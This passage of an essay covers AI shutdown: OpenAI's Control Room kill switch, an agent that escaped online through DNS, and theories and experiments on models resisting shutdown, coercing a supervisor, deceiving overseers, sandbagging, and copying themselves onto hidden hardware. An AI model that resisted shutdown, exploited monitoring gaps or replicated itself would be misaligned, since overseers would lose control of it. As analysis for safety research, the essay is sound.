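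The September escape soon tested the system. On the 20th, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the internet's address-lookup service. The monitor caught it, according to The Insider's Russian-language report, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, puts the time to stop the agent at two and a half hours, much longer than the rule's two half-hours combined. This doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule, because the time it allows is counted from when the monitoring system surfaces a problem, not from when the problem begins. The delay was also much shorter than the nine-day delay in July.

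On 9 November OpenAI announced a faster brake, called Control Room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* sets out how it works:

1. Each research job obtains an identifier from Control Room before it starts.
2. Whenever the job wants output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software and accelerators that run the model.
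3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the engine refuses the request.

The engines handle so many requests that they store a permission for a short time instead of checking it for each one. A stopped job can therefore continue for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI says it is working to reduce this delay to zero.

An agent might try to escape by disabling Control Room. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system is built to stop model output if it goes down, so an agent that disabled it would also stop its own output. An ordinary fault in Control Room stops research too. The Insider reports that in November this arrangement covered research on the most advanced models, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. The company also keeps checking for models running outside the system, which is the right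 check to make after a version was overlooked in July.

Control Room is about as close as anyone has come to a single off switch, but it covers only OpenAI's research machines, and the 35 seconds it takes are just the last part of the delay. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start when the order reaches Control Room, after somebody or something has noticed the problem and decided to act. The job's own program can also keep running without its model. A script that an agent wrote an hour earlier might still be copying files. OpenAI has published no independent tests, and no figures for how often it has used the system or how many of those stops were false alarms.

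People are now the slowest part of a shutdown. OpenAI is building a system to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page, and it eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe cases. That would remove human hesitation, but also the person who might notice that an alarm was false. A mistaken shutdown would hardly matter for a research test but could matter a lot for a service that a hospital is using.

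### What dependence costs

Papernot expects that denying an AI system computing power will become harder to justify as daily life relies more on AI, because legitimate uses will stop along with the dangerous one. He calls the costs "enormous" but gives no figure. There is little direct evidence of their size, since companies have mostly shut down AI systems that few outsiders used. Accidental failures of other systems give a better idea.

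In October 2025 a fault in the address system at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites in several countries for about 15 hours. Amazon's data centres elsewhere were still running, but many customers had not arranged to use them, or unknowingly relied on another company that hadn't.

The failure on Friday 13 November 2026 began with one router. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, was replacing old copper lines with fibre-optic ones. In El Dorado, Arkansas, a technician from its contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install the new router in October. He tried again, unaware that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, and eventually forced the installation through. The router then flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation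 led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports this account, which the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. Bedford described the findings as preliminary. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router.

The flood disrupted communications and radar at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. Flights across the country stayed on the ground for nearly five hours, and Cyprus Mail's *Root cause of US aviation shutdown not yet determined, Duffy says* (2026) reports more than 18,000 cancellations. The FAA is normally good at passing work from a troubled centre to its neighbours. It could not this time because the fault had hit the primary and backup systems together, an aviation safety expert explains in WFTV's *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter*. The 68 previous installations had caused no trouble, so past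 experience gave little warning.

Although the shutdown in Arkansas was accidental, the FAA ordered a halt to flights as a precaution, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*. More than 4,000 aircraft landed without an incident, the homeland security secretary told Congress (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). People will evidently stop a vital service at great expense when the danger is obvious, one body has clear authority, and everyone has practised what to do next. All three conditions may be missing when an alarm about an AI comes at two in the morning.

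Microsoft's email, some banking portals and an internal network at the National Security Agency also failed within days of the grounding. According to The Straits Times' *‘Malicious’ activity not behind US tech outages, say security officials*, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress on 18 November that these were separate outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes", and other officials said they had seen no sign of an attack. Bedford said speculation that AI had a part in the FAA's failure was unfounded.

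AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the other outages. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that two unnamed people attributed most of them to efforts to fix security flaws quickly with AI. Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, gave a similar explanation for some of them in Fox 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages*. Officials have not confirmed either account. If they're right, companies already depend on AI to find holes in their software before attackers do, and switching it off would leave them more exposed. Derek Bambauer, another law professor at Florida, raises this objection to kill switches in the Arizona Daily Star.

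An organisation that loses an AI supplier for good has to rebuild whatever relied on it, whereas an outage ends when engineers fix the fault. In February 2026, after a dispute over the military's use of Anthropic's products, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them at once, but he gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase them out. A judge suspended the order the following month, so nobody knows how long the removal would have taken.

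Organisations can reduce the disruption by preparing. Security executives interviewed by ITPro recommend listing every process that uses an AI model, finding out which supplier it depends on, and keeping an alternative model ready. This is good advice for a hospital, but a harness that switches to another supplier when the first one fails will also do so when someone has cut off the model because the agent was misbehaving. It would be better for the hospital's staff to take over the essential work and approve a new model themselves. That is slower and more expensive, and small companies that rely on a single supplier are probably the least able to afford it.

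### When it is worth stopping

Suppose an alarm has gone off and nobody knows whether it is true. Let *p* be the chance that it is, *L* the loss that a shutdown would avert if so, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. Stopping is worthwhile on average when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

However, *p* can be small even when the monitor is fairly good. Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the monitor flags half of the dangerous sessions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In 100,000 sessions, it flags 50 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. So 50 of the 1,049 alarms are true, and *p* is about 4.8 per cent. A shutdown is then worth it if the resulting loss is 1 per cent of *L*, but not if it is 10 per cent.

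It is plausible that a monitor would catch only half of attacks. Anthropic tested the monitoring described in its risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, against 40 simulated attacks, trying each one ten times. Axios reports that the monitor missed half of the attacks on all ten tries and caught only eight of them every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for this test, so we can't infer from the result how often a monitor would miss real ones. The other two figures are made up, and *p* depends heavily on both.

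The same alarm can justify one kind of shutdown and not another. At 4.8 per cent, it easily justifies suspending a session, which takes a few minutes of somebody's time, but *L* would have to be enormous to justify cutting the power to a data centre full of other people's work. This is a good reason to have switches at every layer, since a company whose only option is to shut everything down will often, quite reasonably, leave the system running.

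Checking alarms before acting on them can also change whether a shutdown is worthwhile. If responders correctly confirmed 90 per cent of the true alarms and cleared 90 per cent of the false ones, 45 true alarms and about 100 false ones would remain. That would raise *p* to 31 per cent and make a shutdown costing 10 per cent of *L* worthwhile. This is the case for OpenAI's half-hour of checking, but responders would wrongly clear five dangerous sessions, and part of the loss may occur while they are still checking.

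Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks lawmakers should require monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that there are not yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". The arithmetic partly supports him, because cutting the rate of false alarms from 1 to 0.1 per cent would raise *p* from 4.8 to about 33 per cent, while a faster switch would not change it. But monitoring prevents harm only if somebody can act on the alarm. And OpenAI's agents did grab other people's computers in July, although the company was able to shut them down.

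The rule works poorly for very large losses. If *L* is the end of humanity, *p* × *L* exceeds almost any cost, and under the rule people should shut the system down at every alarm, however weak. The rule then becomes an argument against running the system in the first place. *L* must also include only the loss that the shutdown would prevent, so it is smaller if the agent can keep operating with another company's model.

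Finally, a company deciding whether to shut down its system may not count the losses that fall on others. Vermeer argues that if a company isn't liable for the damage caused by failing to use its kill switch, using it may never be rational for the company, which would face angry customers and possible lawsuits for stopping their work. In the earlier example of the 4.8 per cent alarm, suppose a shutdown costs 1 per cent of *L*. If the company would bear only a tenth of the loss itself, stopping saves it an expected 0.48 per cent of *L*, less than half of what the shutdown costs. The company therefore leaves the system running, although everyone together would be better off if it stopped. Making the company liable for the whole loss would correct this, provided that it could pay and someone could prove afterwards whose agent caused the damage.

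## Whether an AI system would resist shutdown or hide the danger

OpenAI's agents got around its restrictions in July while trying to pass a test. A system trying to avoid being switched off would be harder to stop. It might ignore an order to shut down, or behave so well that nobody gave the order. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for years about whether to expect this, and researchers can now test for it in working models.

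### A reason to stay on

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gave the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. If it can work out that it can't fetch the coffee once somebody has switched it off, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a fear of death. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the point, arguing that very different agents are likely to share some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, because these help with so many final goals. He called this instrumental convergence.

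In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) finds two gaps between this argument and the conclusion that people couldn't shut down a dangerous AI. The first is that an agent may have many goals. An assistant trying to finish a report and respect its user's wishes has a reason to carry on and a reason to stop if the user asks it to. Bostrom's thesis doesn't establish which reason is stronger.

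The second gap is between ordinary cases and catastrophic ones. Shutdown matters most when a system's actions would otherwise lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. But such a catastrophe would also thwart most goals a system might have. A system that books holidays, for example, would have no customers left. To conclude that it would resist shutdown even then, we have to assume that it places no value on human welfare, or that its other goals outweigh the catastrophe.

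The first objection seems right, so the dispute becomes one about what training instils in a model, which nobody can yet reliably determine from its weights. The second is weaker than it looks, because a system's actions can lead to catastrophe without the system believing that they will. People would want to switch it off early, while the evidence was still debatable, and a system that thought its operators were mistaken would see the shutdown only as an interruption to its work. The objection also assumes that the system needs people. If machines could keep themselves running without human labour, human extinction would interfere with far fewer goals.

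### Thornley's theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley tried to make the argument more rigorous in 2024. He imagined an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. His theorem says that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will reliably try to bring one about. So we can count on it to leave the button alone only if it has no preference either way. The theorem rests on six assumptions about the agent:

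- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome that it likes better.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes that it likes equally.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

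Thorstad disputes only the last of the six. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes may object to interfering with the button once a person has asked it to stop, because that would mean defying the request. An urgent demand to shut down also suggests that something may be badly wrong, so a sensible agent should become less confident that carrying on is a good idea.

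Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that this matters only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after people have emphatically warned it not to. He says that his dog doesn't always do what he wants but will not eat him. His point about the burden of proof is fair, but the comparison is reassuring partly because we know a lot about how dogs behave.

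In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gave another formal argument, based on the fact that training doesn't settle what a model will do in situations it wasn't trained on. If every set of goals that fits the training is equally likely, the model will probably favour staying on in some of those situations. Thorstad rejects the idea that they are equally likely. Somebody who has learned not to steal garden snakes doesn't need to be taught separately not to steal albino ones, and AI models also apply what they learn to new cases, if imperfectly. He is probably right, since models would otherwise be useless outside their training. But experiments in 2026 showed that a model can obey in one kind of task and disobey in another.

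### A machine that is unsure what people want

One way to remove a machine's reason to resist shutdown is to build it to try to do what is best for a person while being uncertain what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot of this kind, which can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

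Take an act that has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Lets an informed person decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by letting a person decide whether it acts, provided she always chooses correctly. She allows the act when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so the robot does strictly better by leaving the decision to her whenever it thinks the act could turn out good or bad.

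The advantage shrinks if she makes mistakes. Suppose she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad. Letting her decide is then worth 6 − 14*e*, which falls to zero when *e* is about 43 per cent. Above that, the robot would do better to switch itself off, which is worth zero.

The dangerous case is a confident robot. If it puts the chance that the act is good at 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and letting a perfect judge decide is worth 9.9. If the person deciding errs more than about 2 per cent of the time, that advantage disappears, and by the robot's own estimate it would serve her better by bypassing her. If the robot is completely certain that the act is good, any chance that she will err is enough to favour bypassing her. The authors give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. A much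 more capable system might see adults in the same way.

The advantage can also vanish if the robot has other ways of finding out what people want, because it might then do better to disable the switch, find out and decide for itself. Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that is too uncertain will defer but be too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that some uncertainty is still necessary, because a robot with none will disable the switch if the person is not fully rational.

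All these results assume that the robot's aim is the person's good. A robot with some other aim would learn nothing relevant to that aim from her decision. The game is therefore a guide to what designers should try to build, but it does not show whether today's training methods produce such a robot.

### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses an unusual proposal that others had also explored, which is to make being shut down the AI's main goal and the useful work people want from it a secondary goal. A system too weak to reach its off switch would do the work, while a dangerously capable one would reach the switch and turn itself off.

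The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The inner one would be deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability could use it to get out and reach an off switch just outside. For example, if visiting a particular website opened the inner sandbox, an AI that gained unrestricted internet access could shut itself down at once. The outer sandbox would be as strong as possible. The AI would cooperate fully with this tripwire, whereas it might try to avoid an ordinary one.

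Conitzer is frank about the difficulties. The AI might shut itself down in a destructive way, or first create other AIs to make sure that it stayed off. It might put off the shutdown while it changed the world to make its plan more likely to succeed. Training might not give it the intended goal at all. People might also come to depend on the system for years before it finally worked out how to switch itself off. His informal proof that the scheme would work needs four assumptions:

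1. For every dangerous set of abilities, a lesser set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. People will test a system between those two levels before they try a more powerful one.
3. That system will escape and press the button immediately.
4. People will then stop building stronger systems.

The fourth may be the hardest to believe, because a company whose model kept switching itself off would have a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. OpenAI did much the same after its agents' escapes in 2026.

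Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time, while working well for however long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tried this in 2026 with simple agents that collect coins on a grid, and reported near-optimal results by their own measures. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up useful work. In his example, pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five, which is long enough to collect another coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but an agent trained Thornley's way chooses between the short game and the long one at random, however many coins the long game offers. This loss may be worth accepting if shutdown resistance (behaviour that prevents or delays a system being switched off) is a serious danger, but Thorstad doubts that anybody has shown that it is.

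### What models do when told to stop

Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran the best-known experiment on shutdown resistance. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

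How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. When the user's message told them to comply, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the message made clear that this applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2 per cent when it said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal review, notes that, contrary to what a developer would expect, models were more likely to resist when the researchers moved the command from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

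*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter measure, counting anything but immediate compliance as a failure. With no advance warning, the model complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. When the user's message warned it that a shutdown might come and told it to comply, the figure rose to 84 per cent. When the message also made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths, the model complied every time, even when the team told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The clearer instructions also worked every time on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs or more.

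The team concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction took priority, and that the experiment was poor evidence of a survival drive. When the shutdown order came after the models had finished the maths, all three complied in every run. This result especially supports the team's reading, because a system that valued its own existence would have had just as much reason to resist then.

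A critic in the comments replied that this misses the point of the older argument, which never required a survival drive. A model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is doing what Omohundro predicted. Clear instructions can override that reasoning in one setting, but developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might discover. A defender of the findings answered that the experiment is evidence only of avoiding shutdown to complete an assigned task, not of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The critic saw no important difference, because a model that reasons further will find that staying on helps with other tasks too.

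Both have a point, but the critic's matters more for safety. An operator who needs to stop an agent has much the same problem whether it resists to preserve itself or to finish its arithmetic. The defender's point is still useful because clearer instructions might work on an agent that resists only to finish its task, but would do little against a real survival drive. Even perfect compliance in 1,000 runs doesn't rule out disobedience. If the true rate of disobedience were 0.3 per cent, 1,000 clean runs would still happen about one time in twenty, and about 3,000 runs in every million would be disobedient.

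Newer models did much better in a larger test, but it differed too much from Schlatter's to prove that they had improved. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of programming work. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two benchmarks and recorded conversations from real developers. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent in the developers' conversations.

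The researchers also ran the benchmarks without the signature check. In another test, they planted fake shutdown requests in the files and data that the models read while working. The correct response was to keep working. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
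| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

If a model stops readily but can't check whether a request is genuine, an outsider can easily stop it too. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most genuine requests and most fake ones, while Qwen ignored every fake request and nearly half the genuine ones. Some of what looks like disobedience is therefore reasonable suspicion. On Terminal-Bench 2, doubt about the request was the most common reason the models gave for not stopping.

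But suspicion doesn't explain every failure to stop. In about 300 of the 63,000 tests, based on the published rates, a model checked the signature, learned that the request was genuine and still didn't stop. Some models kept going in order to finish or submit their work. When Kimi K3 was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and was told to stop, it treated the warning as a reason to hurry. This behavior is closer to persisting with a task than to self-preservation, but it would be just as harmful if the agent were sending money to strangers.

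These experiments measure whether a model agrees to stop, not whether it can keep going. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's output has no effect until a program carries it out. OpenAI's Control Room blocks any further output from a stopped job, whether or not the model agrees. Asking a model to stop is one of the weaker kinds of off switch, and developers have little reason to rely on it alone.

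### Appearing safe

A model might be more likely to stay on if it prevented a shutdown order than if it disobeyed one. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their test would give a perfect score to an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop.

There is some evidence that models can resist shutdown and deceive their overseers. Thorstad describes an Anthropic experiment from 2025 in which Claude 4 inferred from fictional emails that a supervisor was going to shut it down, and tried to coerce the supervisor into cancelling. *The Law of Stop* cites an experiment in which models acted secretly against their overseers and kept up the deception in over 85 per cent of follow-up questions. It also cites work by Teun van der Weij and others showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. In exercises where models tried to undermine human oversight,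 their success was due as much to the human evaluators becoming trusting and inattentive as to the models' skill. The review stresses that such experiments show that this behaviour is possible, not how common it is.

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini's written reasoning often included speculation that the shutdown message was a trick or part of the puzzle. Biyani and colleagues used two other models to estimate how likely each of their transcripts was to come from a test. The benchmark transcripts averaged 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. The developers' conversations averaged 0.79, about the same as genuine transcripts from ordinary use, so these conversations may better show how the models behave when they don't suspect a test.

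Passing a safety test is weak evidence that an AI system is harmless if a dangerous system would be good at hiding its aims. Testing helps only if that concealment sometimes fails. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a dangerous aim and hides it well enough to pass every test, while 90 per cent of harmless models pass. Among the models that pass, 1.1 per cent are then hiding a dangerous aim, slightly more than the 1 per cent before testing.

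So far, AI systems' attempts to hide what they are doing have often failed. OpenAI's staff found its agents' message board, although they didn't understand what it meant, and the company's newer monitors should make hiding harder. It is unclear whether much more capable systems will also fail to hide, because a monitor that has never caught a skilled deceiver might be very good or might be missing all of them.

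### The threat of destruction

People's plans to destroy a dangerous AI could affect how it behaves. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that, under present law, humans and AIs with different goals would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other did, even though both would be better off at peace.

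The following numbers, chosen only for illustration, have that structure. The AI's payoff comes first.

| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI leaves people alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **The AI attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If people attack, it gets 1 by attacking too and 0 by keeping the peace. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both kept the peace.

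This calculation assumes that an attack on an unsuspecting opponent succeeds. No existing AI system could defeat humanity, so a more realistic calculation includes the AI's chance of winning, *q*. If victory is worth 5, peace 3 and defeat 0, attacking is worth 5*q* on average, so the AI should attack only if *q* is above 60 per cent and should appear safe until then. Years of good behaviour would not show that the AI was harmless, because an AI waiting for a better chance of winning would behave in the same way.

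If the AI instead expects people to destroy it soon, so that peace is worth only 1, it should attack once *q* exceeds 20 per cent. The threat meant to keep people safe has given the AI a reason to attack earlier, with a lower chance of success. Shutting systems down and keeping their weights could be less provocative than destroying them, if the system believed that somebody might switch it back on.

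*Beyond control the strategic case for AI rights*, an essay on LessWrong, summarises why Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be turned off would fail to make peace more valuable to AIs. Any security the AI gains comes at the expense of human control, so the AI would have strong reason to expect people to break their promise not to turn it off once keeping it hurt their interests. The peace would also be fragile, because a slight shift in the balance of power could end it.

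Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems basic private-law rights like those of companies, including the rights to own property and make contracts. Humans and AI systems would both gain from trade, so both would have a reason to keep the peace. If trade raised the value of peace to 4, the AI in the example would need an 80 per cent chance of winning before it attacked.

However, the remedy would make shutdown harder. An AI with money and enforceable contracts could pay for computing power, lawyers and human help, and people would find it harder to switch off a system that owed them money. Trade also keeps the peace only while people have something the AI needs, and they would have much less to offer one that could do without human labour. The model also treats people as a single actor, when they are really rival companies and governments, some of which might trade with an AI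 that others were trying to destroy.

It is not clear that any current system sees itself as a party to such a conflict. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run in which it was told that a newer model would replace it. Salib and Goldstein warn about more capable systems with lasting aims of their own. It would be unwise to wait for proof that such a system exists before deciding how to treat it.

### Whether an AI would fear its successor

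The same reasoning might make an AI reluctant to build a better one. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable system threatens its AI creator for the same reasons it threatens people. The new system may acquire different goals in training and get rid of anything in its way, including the old system. An AI that made paper clips by bending metal might create a successor whose goal was to cast them, and the two would compete for the metal.

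Salib thinks AIs will probably gain three abilities in order of difficulty: understanding this danger, building better AI, and making sure that the better AI shares its creator's goals. An AI with only the first two would hold off on building better AI. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the decision is up to the AIs.

AI systems showed little sign of such reluctance in 2026. Anthropic uses its models for research into making later ones more capable, and Amodei, not Claude, decided on the delays the company announced in November. Gemini's indifference to being replaced also counts against Salib, although Gemini may not have treated the threat as real. He could reply that these systems are not yet human-level in his sense, or that they are tools carrying out people's instructions, and his argument excludes such tools.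 His prediction would then stand, but it would give little reassurance if people kept using such tools to build something much more capable.

Salib's argument also depends on AIs caring enough about their goals to protect them. An AI that refused to build a successor to protect its goals would probably also object to being retrained or switched off. Salib suggests that such AIs might secretly obstruct human researchers trying to build better ones.

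Salib considers running the same program on faster chips a relatively limited and low-risk way for an AI to improve itself. The AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, though, which would give people a better chance of noticing and limiting what it was doing. He adds that running much faster could itself give the AI new goals that conflict with its present ones. An AI could also avoid retraining by copying itself, but Salib expects that the copies might become rivals, because an AI trained to make paper clips itself may not value the ones its copy makes. In 2026, however, OpenAI's agents cooperated by sharing notes and credentials.

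## Copies on other machines

Each copy of an AI needs hardware to run on, but switching off one server leaves the weights intact on disks, in backups and on other servers. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that during training, developers spread copies of the weights over many chips and save snapshots of the unfinished model. Even a developer that had erased every copy could not prove it to a rival government, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

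A file on a disk does nothing by itself, though. A working copy also needs accelerators with enough memory to hold the weights, electricity, a network connection to act through, and somebody to pay for it all, willingly or because the AI has deceived them. People who can't find the file may still be able to trace the machine through its owner or its electricity bill.

An agent's harness is much easier to copy than its model, but the company that serves the model can cut off the copy's access to it. An agent that also copied the model's weights would no longer need that company, but it would need a lot of hardware to run them.

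### How big a copy is

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. Developers used to store each number in 32 bits, but 8 or 4 bits are now common, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks the industry. A byte is 8 bits, so the weights take up

- 10¹² × 1 byte = 1,000 GB at 8 bits each, or
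- 10¹² × ½ byte = 500 GB at 4 bits each.

Barnett gives a similar figure, about 1,000 GB, for the leading models whose weights anyone can download.

A common type of server has eight accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in total. The 4-bit version fits with 140 GB to spare, some of which the model needs for the text it is processing. The 8-bit version needs at least 13 of these accelerators, so in practice it takes two servers. Nvidia's later H200 has 141 GB, so a single server with eight of them has 1,128 GB, enough for the 8-bit version. A 4-bit copy is usually slightly less accurate than the original.

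Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators to train but can then run on a few. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. He concludes that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because containing one afterwards would be much harder. The calculation above supports his claim about the difference in hardware.

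Even so, a server like this would be hard to keep in a spare room. Nvidia's H100, the best-known 80 GB accelerator, draws up to 700 watts, so eight draw up to 5.6 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a data centre's total power consumption at roughly twice that of its AI chips. At that ratio, one server would need about 11 kilowatts, as much as nine average American homes use. The eight chips alone would cost about $200,000, at about $25,000 each.

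### How many copies would fit

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. If every chip had 80 GB of memory and every server held eight chips, they would fill 2.5 million servers, enough for 2.5 million copies of the 4-bit model or 1.25 million of the 8-bit one. But some chips have much less memory, and some have more. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives a firmer minimum. Its quarterly estimates add up to about 3.6 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024, enough to fill 450,000 servers.

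The world's stock of AI computing power has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits Google with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the total was about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that this stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were added that year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the amount of computing power sold grows about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, 2026 would add about 33 million, bringing the total to roughly 53 million.

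The table shows how much of the stock the 8-bit model would occupy, at 16 accelerators per copy. The 4-bit version would need half as much. The last column assumes that memory has grown at the same rate as computing power.

| Copies | Accelerators | Share of stock, late 2025 (20 million) | Share of stock, late 2026 (about 53 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,600 | 0.008% | 0.003% |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
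| 1,000,000 | 16,000,000 | 80% | 30% |

Ten thousand copies could do a lot of work, and counting the world's chips wouldn't reveal them, because Epoch's estimates typically have a range of about a factor of two. But a million copies would use nearly a third of the supply, and AI companies want more chips than they can buy, so somebody would notice.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They could therefore search most of the places where a large model can run, if they were willing to look at what their customers were doing. The remaining 29 per cent would still hold about 360,000 copies of the 8-bit model.

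Some of those chips are missing from official records. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be enough for about 41,000 copies. The buyers presumably want to use these chips, so few are likely to be sitting unused where a rogue AI (one acting outside the control of anyone responsible for it) could run on them. But the smuggling shows that many accelerators can change hands without the authorities knowing where they went.

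### Tests of self-replication

An AI may be unable to copy itself onto other machines even if they have room. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills involved. AISI's *RepliBench* defines autonomous replication as an AI system's ability to create copies of itself that can replicate across the internet. The test divides this ability into tasks such as obtaining computing power and keeping access to it.

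AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble installing a copy and keeping it running. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

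A real attempt by a model to copy itself to other machines has to get through every stage. If there were four stages and the model had a 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all four 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). Ten independent attempts would give it a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but only if nobody noticed the failures. Monitoring therefore helps even when it misses most attempts, because detecting one can let people stop the rest.

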